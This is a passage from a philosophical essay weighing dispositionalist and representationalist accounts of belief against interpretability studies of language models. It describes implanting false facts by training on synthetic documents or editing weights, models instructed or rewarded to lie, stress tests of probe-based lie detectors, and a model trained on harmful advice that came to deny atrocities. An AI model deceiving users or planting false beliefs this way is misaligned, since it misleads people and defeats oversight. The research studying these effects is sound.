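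Even a structure that met the condition would not obviously refute Schwitzgebel's theory. His concession is hard to reconcile with the what-we-care-about response he gives in the same post. If aliens with a different architecture would still be believers, finding the structure for a belief in humans shouldn't change what belief is. The concession makes more sense as a prediction that such a discovery would give us a good practical reason to use the word "belief" differently.

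Schwitzgebel's other remarks fit this interpretation. Near the end of *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he allowed that neuroscience might one day find a specific neural basis for each belief. He added that his account would still be useful now, even if such a discovery made it obsolete. In the comments on the 2022 post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he said that a perfect representational architecture would be a new "reference magnet" for "belief". A reference magnet is a natural category that fits our use of a word so well that the word comes to refer to it, even if our use alone doesn't settle what the word refers to. H₂O is a plausible reference magnet for "water".

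The later defence leaves less room for the concession. In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel requires surface facts to constitute belief, not merely covary with it, so a perfect correlation with some internal structure would not refute him. He does allow scientific reasons to override our intuitions about cases. The summary of his chapter *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* describes dispositionalism as "flexibly minimalist about cognitive architecture", which makes it compatible with almost any discovery. An account of fragility as a disposition to break is no worse for being compatible with anything a chemist might find, and the same reply is available to critics who may complain that dispositionalism now rules out very little.

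### Whether different models share a structure

A structure would be a stronger reference magnet if many kinds of believer had it. Researchers can look for shared structure across language models, though not across humans and aliens. The closest comparisons are between a model and its descendants. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored the attention heads of base models for truthfulness and tested whether the scores carried over to models derived from them, such as Vicuna-7B from LLaMA2-7B. Such inheritance would not be very surprising, because a descendant starts with its ancestor's weights.

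Further training can also rearrange the internal structure a model inherits. Ying and colleagues found that in base models, probes transferred much better between ordinary factual claims and cases of agreeing with a mistaken user than in the chat versions. Chat training apparently moved the two kinds of case onto more separate directions. However, it may also have changed how readily the models agreed with users, so this is not a clear example of structure changing while dispositions stay the same.

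Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three models with no common ancestor: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. One model's activations have no fixed relation to another's, so they first needed a way to translate between them. They ran the same 12,800 neutral texts through each pair of models and found the linear map that best predicted one model's activations from the other's. They used no truth labels at this stage.

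If the activation h of model B predicts the activation of model A as Mh + b, a probe for A with weights w gives approximately the score

w · (Mh + b) = (Mᵀw) · h + w · b

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. So Mᵀw is a probe for model B. Suppose that each activation has two numbers, and that A's are B's second number followed by twice B's first. If B's activation is (3, 1), A's is (1, 6). A probe for A with weights (1, 0.5) gives 1 + 3 = 4. The translated probe has weights (1, 1) and gives 3 + 1 = 4 in model B. The two models arrange the same information differently, and the translation recovers it.

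Sadeghi and Becker translated probes for truthfulness and for whether a review was positive between each pair of models, in both directions, for a total of twelve comparisons. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. If that probe had an AUC of 0.97, for example, a translated probe that kept 85% would have an AUC of about 0.90.

They also translated directions for changing the models' output. These kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, less than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The models' directions for detecting truth therefore seem more alike than their directions for changing answers. This matters to a realizer functionalist, who needs to find the state that causes the answer. Within each model, too, the direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the effect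 on answers that the difference of means had.

These results call for caution for several reasons. The maps predicted activations less well for the test material than for neutral text, which may explain part of the lost effect. Most of the comparisons were inconclusive by the standards Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. They also point out that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the receiving model, not that the two representations are identical. All three models learned from large amounts of human writing and have broadly similar designs, so any structure they share might reflect their common origins.

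If later work found the same structure for each belief in every capable model, whatever its design or training, the representationalist's case would be a good deal stronger. One kind of state would explain the behaviour of many believers, and "belief" would have a strong candidate for a reference magnet. This would not prove the fourth premise, because a role functionalist could say that there was only one practical way to fill the role. Schwitzgebel could still say that Alpha-1 would be a believer without the structure.

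If the internal structures of different models turned out to differ, and no translation between them worked, this would support dispositionalism. A Llama model and a Qwen model may both output that Paris is in France and rely on this when planning a trip. If both believe it, the structure can't be what their beliefs have in common. A realizer functionalist would have to say that belief is a different structure in each model.

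A representationalist could reply that both models have the same representation in different formats, as two computers can store the same photograph in different kinds of file. This is reasonable, but the representationalist must then explain what makes the two states represent the same fact. Part of the answer may be how each state responds to the world. The rest would have to come from what the states lead the models to say, infer and do. The more the structures differed, the more the representationalist would have to rely on these dispositions to identify the models' beliefs.

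## When internal evidence and behaviour disagree

The two theories attribute different beliefs to a language model only when its internal states don't match its dispositions. Philosophers have mostly had to imagine such cases, as with Andi and the giraffes. Researchers have now come close to producing them by training models on falsehoods, telling them to lie, giving them characters to play, and asking them questions they can only partly answer.

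### Masked dispositions

A thing can have a disposition that doesn't show. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it survives a fall, because the foam masks its fragility. Schwitzgebel allows that beliefs can be masked too. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous may wear them happily for a week while preparing to play a character who loves them. Paralysis can also excuse a believer from acting. But if a person feels certain of something and can speak and move freely, yet lacks any inclination to say it or act on it for no reason, Schwitzgebel expects our intuitions about whether she believes it to collapse or diverge.

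The most obvious mask for a language model is its system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to set the model's role. A model with the system prompt "You are a staunch flat-earther" will deny that the Earth is round, although it normally affirms this. The dispositionalist can say that the model still believes* the Earth is round and that the prompt masks its usual dispositions. But she should be able to identify the mask and show that the usual behaviour returns without it. Otherwise, she could blame a mask for any failure to act like a believer. If the model has only some of the right dispositions and no mask explains why the others are missing, she should call it a case of in-between belief.

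### Teaching a model to bake cakes at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, usually one at a time. Some were plausible claims about recent events, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

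The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a phrase like "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. For the third method, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that supported the false fact, and trained the model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

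They then tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and document training both worked well on tests like these for most of the 24 facts. Direct editing did badly, often changing one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

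Prompting did much worse than document training when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was one of the least plausible. Extra reasoning made little difference to Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

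The document-trained models might have been pretending, so the researchers told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that each false fact was true. It did this on ordinary questions but did poorly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The same instruction hardly changed the document-trained models' answers.

A dispositionalist can conclude that the document-trained model comes close to believing* that cakes bake at 450°F. The edited model has too few of the right dispositions. The prompted model is harder to judge. Someone who learns that she has been misinformed has a good reason to change her mind, so giving way under pressure doesn't show that she never believed the claim. But without its system prompt, the model would go back to 350°F. A representationalist can reach the same verdicts by saying that document training changed what the model had stored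 and prompting did not. If probes detect stored beliefs, they should give different results for the two methods.

### Implanted facts under a probe

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to pairs of answers to the same question, such as "450°F" and "350°F". They counted a false fact as successfully implanted if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct one as false. Both prompting and document training had high success rates, except for the most absurd facts. The probe therefore mostly failed to distinguish facts that a model would soon abandon from facts it would defend.

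If the representationalist treats the probe's score as a measure of belief, she has to say that the prompted model believed 450°F was correct and stopped believing it as soon as someone objected. She would do better to use Chalmers's distinction between judgements and inactive beliefs. The prompted model's activations would encode a temporary judgement in favour of 450°F, while its weights still stored 350°F. In that case the probe measures the judgement, and she needs other evidence of what the weights store.

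A stricter test did find differences. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell the false ones from true statements, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. So a model can act on an implanted fact while its activations still differ from those for genuine knowledge.

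Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding from this difference, as a representationalist might, that the model doesn't really believe the fact. They found that one of the stricter probes relied on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed, as well as the usual features for truth. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have picked up on this. A person can likewise remember the breathless tone of the article where she read a fact and still believe the fact. For the dispositionalist, the difference matters only if it would affect what the model does, for example by leading it to suspect that someone had planted the fact.

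### The inverse-cube law

Researchers trained another model on synthetic documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Nothing is obviously masking the model's dispositions here, since neither answer is clearly a performance or a slip. The dispositionalist should therefore say that the model is in between believing and not believing the inverse-cube law. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably say that it believes both laws, stores them in separate fragments, and retrieves one when calculating and the other when criticising.

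The way Slocum and colleagues trained their models gives fragmentation some support. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. Removing the additional weights restores the original model, so whatever information the original model had about gravity must still be stored. But both sets of weights contribute to each calculation while the model is running, so separate storage doesn't explain why a request for criticism brings out one law and a physics problem the other. To confirm fragmentation, researchers would have to find a separate state for each law and show that erasing one left the answers based on the other intact. Even then, Schwitzgebel could accept the mechanism and still call the model an in-between case.

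The same study also provides evidence on whether a model acquires a belief all at once, as Discreteness suggests. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a fact. Models trained on 10,000 usually gave the false answer to direct questions about the more plausible facts, but performance on a harder test kept improving with more documents. For direct questions, training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it worked much less well for tasks that required the model to apply the fact indirectly. A model can thus learn to state a fact long before it can fully use it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that the model stores the fact early and gains access to it gradually. Averaging over several facts could also hide sudden changes in each.

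### Answers that a model almost never gives

Implanted facts are a problem for a strict representationalist because models behave so much as if they believe them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite problem, in which a probe picks out the correct answer but the model hardly ever gives it. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They generated 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one from a database if it was not among them.

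They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating an answer, or from a linear probe on its activations. In one question, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number, B58, is also the name of a BMW engine.

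| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

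The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. Across all questions, the probe put about 40% more pairs in the right order than the best score based on outputs. This gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated a correct answer and gave the one from the database a probability below 1%. The researchers had trained the probe only on answers that the models generated themselves, so it could not have learned to score answers from the database higher.

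Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows the answer perfectly in these cases, but a model could rank an answer first without accepting it, just as a student who has no idea who wrote a novel may still find one name on a list less unlikely than the others. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would have classified every answer in the table as wrong.

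Representationalists can explain this disagreement by saying that the model has stored the fact about the bus but cannot access it when it answers, much as a person can have a name on the tip of her tongue. But if the model can't use the stored fact in reasoning or action, most representationalists should hesitate to call it a belief.

For the dispositionalist, much depends on how the model responds when someone suggests the answer. Gemma was almost certain to accept "Volvo Buses" as correct, as we would expect of a believer, but it was just as likely to accept "BMW Group". This looks like in-between belief at best. Other prompts might bring out more of the dispositions expected of a believer. Gekhman and colleagues tried one wording of each question and three ways of scoring answers from outputs, but they did not have the model choose between the two companies or reason about what kind of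 vehicle the B58 was. If it would reliably choose Volvo Buses in such tests, the probe had detected a disposition that the original question did not trigger.

### Models that lie on instruction

If a model told to lie still distinguishes true from false internally, both theories can say that it believes one thing and outputs another. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to be dishonest and assess statements incorrectly. Accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10% in Llama 3.1 8B but stayed above 90% in Mistral 7B, which mostly ignored the instruction. In the two models whose activations they studied closely, probes could predict the answer from the middle layers on, under both honest and deceptive instructions. Long and colleagues suggest that the models preserve the facts and switch the answer late in processing,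 though they acknowledge that their probes can't prove this. The instruction to lie also changed the activations most sharply in the early and middle layers, earlier than a late switch would suggest.

A probe may detect the answer a model is supposed to give rather than the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem with a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should report that number if an ally asks for it, and the other number if a rival does.

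| Secret number | Player | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 |

The secret number and the prescribed answer are always the same in rounds with allies and always opposite in rounds with rivals, so a probe trained only on rounds with allies could be tracking either. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing well until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on rounds with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on rounds with rivals, as if the model had reversed the truth internally. A probe trained on both kinds of round had an AUC of 1, so information about the secret number was still present, although the probe may only have been reading a copy of the number in the prompt.

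### Playing a character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar problem with role-play. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then placed both the character's false answer and the ordinary true one after the same character prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the prompt.

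In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words had an AUC of only 0.607. Training it on the same statements in a chat format, and reading the activation at the end of the model's turn, raised this to 0.885. The researchers' own probe reached 0.976. Its training set also included questions the model had been told to answer wrongly, which kept the probe from detecting obedience to instructions instead of truth.

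Many earlier probes did confuse them. In one test, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful. (The exception was a probe that gave reversed results on some of the other tests.)

A flat-earther prompt therefore seems to leave the model's distinction between true and false largely intact. The representationalist can say that the model still represents the Earth as round, while the dispositionalist can say that the prompt masks its belief*. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly define the model's "default belief" as what it consistently outputs as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie.

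Longer conversations can have a stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. Within a few turns, wrong answers scored as more "factual" than right ones along the truth direction. The researchers suspected that this direction tracked the appropriate answer rather than the true one, so they trained a new probe on examples that included opposite-day conversations.

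The new direction still flipped in other conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Answers about these topics switched sides along the direction, while answers about basic science stayed roughly in place. The effect was similar whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had supplied it. A science-fiction story had much less effect than a conversation the model appeared to have taken part in.

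Gemma's position along the truth direction shifted for claims about its own consciousness. If that position were enough for belief, Gemma would have changed its mind, but Lampinen and colleagues think it was more likely playing a role. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the position flipped with each change of side. The role-playing interpretation is sensible, but it depends on comparing the internal state with the model's behaviour across the conversation, which is the kind of evidence a dispositionalist would ask for. The flips may also reflect another fault in the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their more robust probe only on single exchanges, so it's unclear how it would perform in these conversations.

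### When a role becomes permanent

Training can make a role part of how a model normally behaves, unlike a mask, which should be removable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes experiments in which researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of historical figures such as Darwin. They tested claims that are now known to be false but that the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They measured how far training moved a claim's probe score on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. They also checked how often the model stood by a claim when told that many experts disagreed, and how often it reasoned from the claim in other answers.

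| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The researchers trained the last row's model on harmful advice, which made it misbehave much more widely. Its false claims were also different, and the largest internal shifts were for denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people who committed them.

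After the lightest training, the model usually abandoned the character's false claims when someone objected. It defended them 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the same period. The model with deeper character training defended the false claims almost as often as the lightly trained model defended true ones, yet its probe score had moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true.

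This is probably the clearest case in which the theories could lead to different conclusions. A representationalist who trusts the probe may say that the model has learned a very thorough performance. A dispositionalist can reply that a performance which survives objections and guides reasoning is most of what believing amounts to. The dispositionalist would still want to know whether the model drops the claims without the persona prompt, since the researchers included that prompt in their tests. The representationalist should also be cautious, because deeper training rotated the truth direction a long way from its original position. A small shift also need not leave a claim near the false end, because many of these claims were plausible to begin with and already scored 0.43 on average after the lightest training.

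### Whether dispositionalism rules anything out

A critic may think that the dispositionalist has reached these verdicts too easily. She can cite a model's behaviour when it acts like a believer, and when it doesn't, she can say that something masks the disposition or that the state a probe detects is a cognitive disposition. If every readable state counts as a disposition, dispositionalism is compatible with any result. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a related complaint about "slipperiness". Schwitzgebel holds that a full description of a person's dispositions settles what that person believes, but they point out that the structure of the person's representations partly determines those dispositions.

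Schwitzgebel's account excludes the simplest version of this move, because it ties cognitive dispositions to behaviour and experience, not to low-level architecture. A pattern of activation therefore doesn't count just because a probe can read it. If the state that ranks "Volvo Buses" first had no influence on anything Gemma would output, Gemma would not believe* that Volvo Buses makes the B58, however accurate the probe was.

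Deciding which circumstances should count is harder. A model will output "Volvo Buses" if a user tells it to, but this is no evidence of belief*. When Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. That is a disposition of the model and the probe together, and it would be odd to attribute it to the model alone. The dispositionalist could count only prompts that elicit the answer from a model that has learned the fact but not from a similar model that hasn't. A reminder that the B58 is a bus might pass this test, but a prompt containing the answer would not. The line will sometimes be vague, but Schwitzgebel already accepts vagueness about belief.

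With these restrictions, the theory rules some things out. If the model still denied that the Earth was round after the flat-earther prompt was removed, a dispositionalist could not say that the prompt had masked a belief* in a round Earth. The inverse-cube model can't count as a full believer in either law unless someone finds a mask. Still, no probe result could refute dispositionalism by itself. Representationalists have similar leeway, since they can describe an unspoken answer as stored without access, a contradiction as two fragments, and a prompted falsehood as a passing judgement.

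### Predicting behaviour from a probe

Probes can also be useful to a dispositionalist, because nobody can test a model in every situation that matters. If internal states give rise to a model's dispositions, a probe may reveal dispositions that nothing has yet triggered. The study of historical personas provides modest evidence of this. When challenged, the models defended about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, compared with about 27% of claims one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it was in the expected direction for 14 of the 15 personas.

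The results for implanted facts show the risk of relying on a probe alone. The standard probe gave similar results for prompted and document-trained models, so it would not have predicted that the prompted models would abandon the implanted facts when challenged. The probe may predict what a model will do in its present context better than how it will respond to a challenge.

The probe designed by von Klinski and colleagues comes closer to detecting an untriggered disposition. While the model is playing a flat-earther, the probe can pick out the answer it would give as an ordinary assistant. But the researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the probe could be tracking either the truth or the model's usual view. They could separate the two by taking a model that Slocum and colleagues had trained to accept 450°F and having it play a baker who insists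 on 350°F. A probe that tracked the truth would favour 350°F. If it favoured 450°F, it would be detecting what the model is disposed to output once it stops playing the baker.
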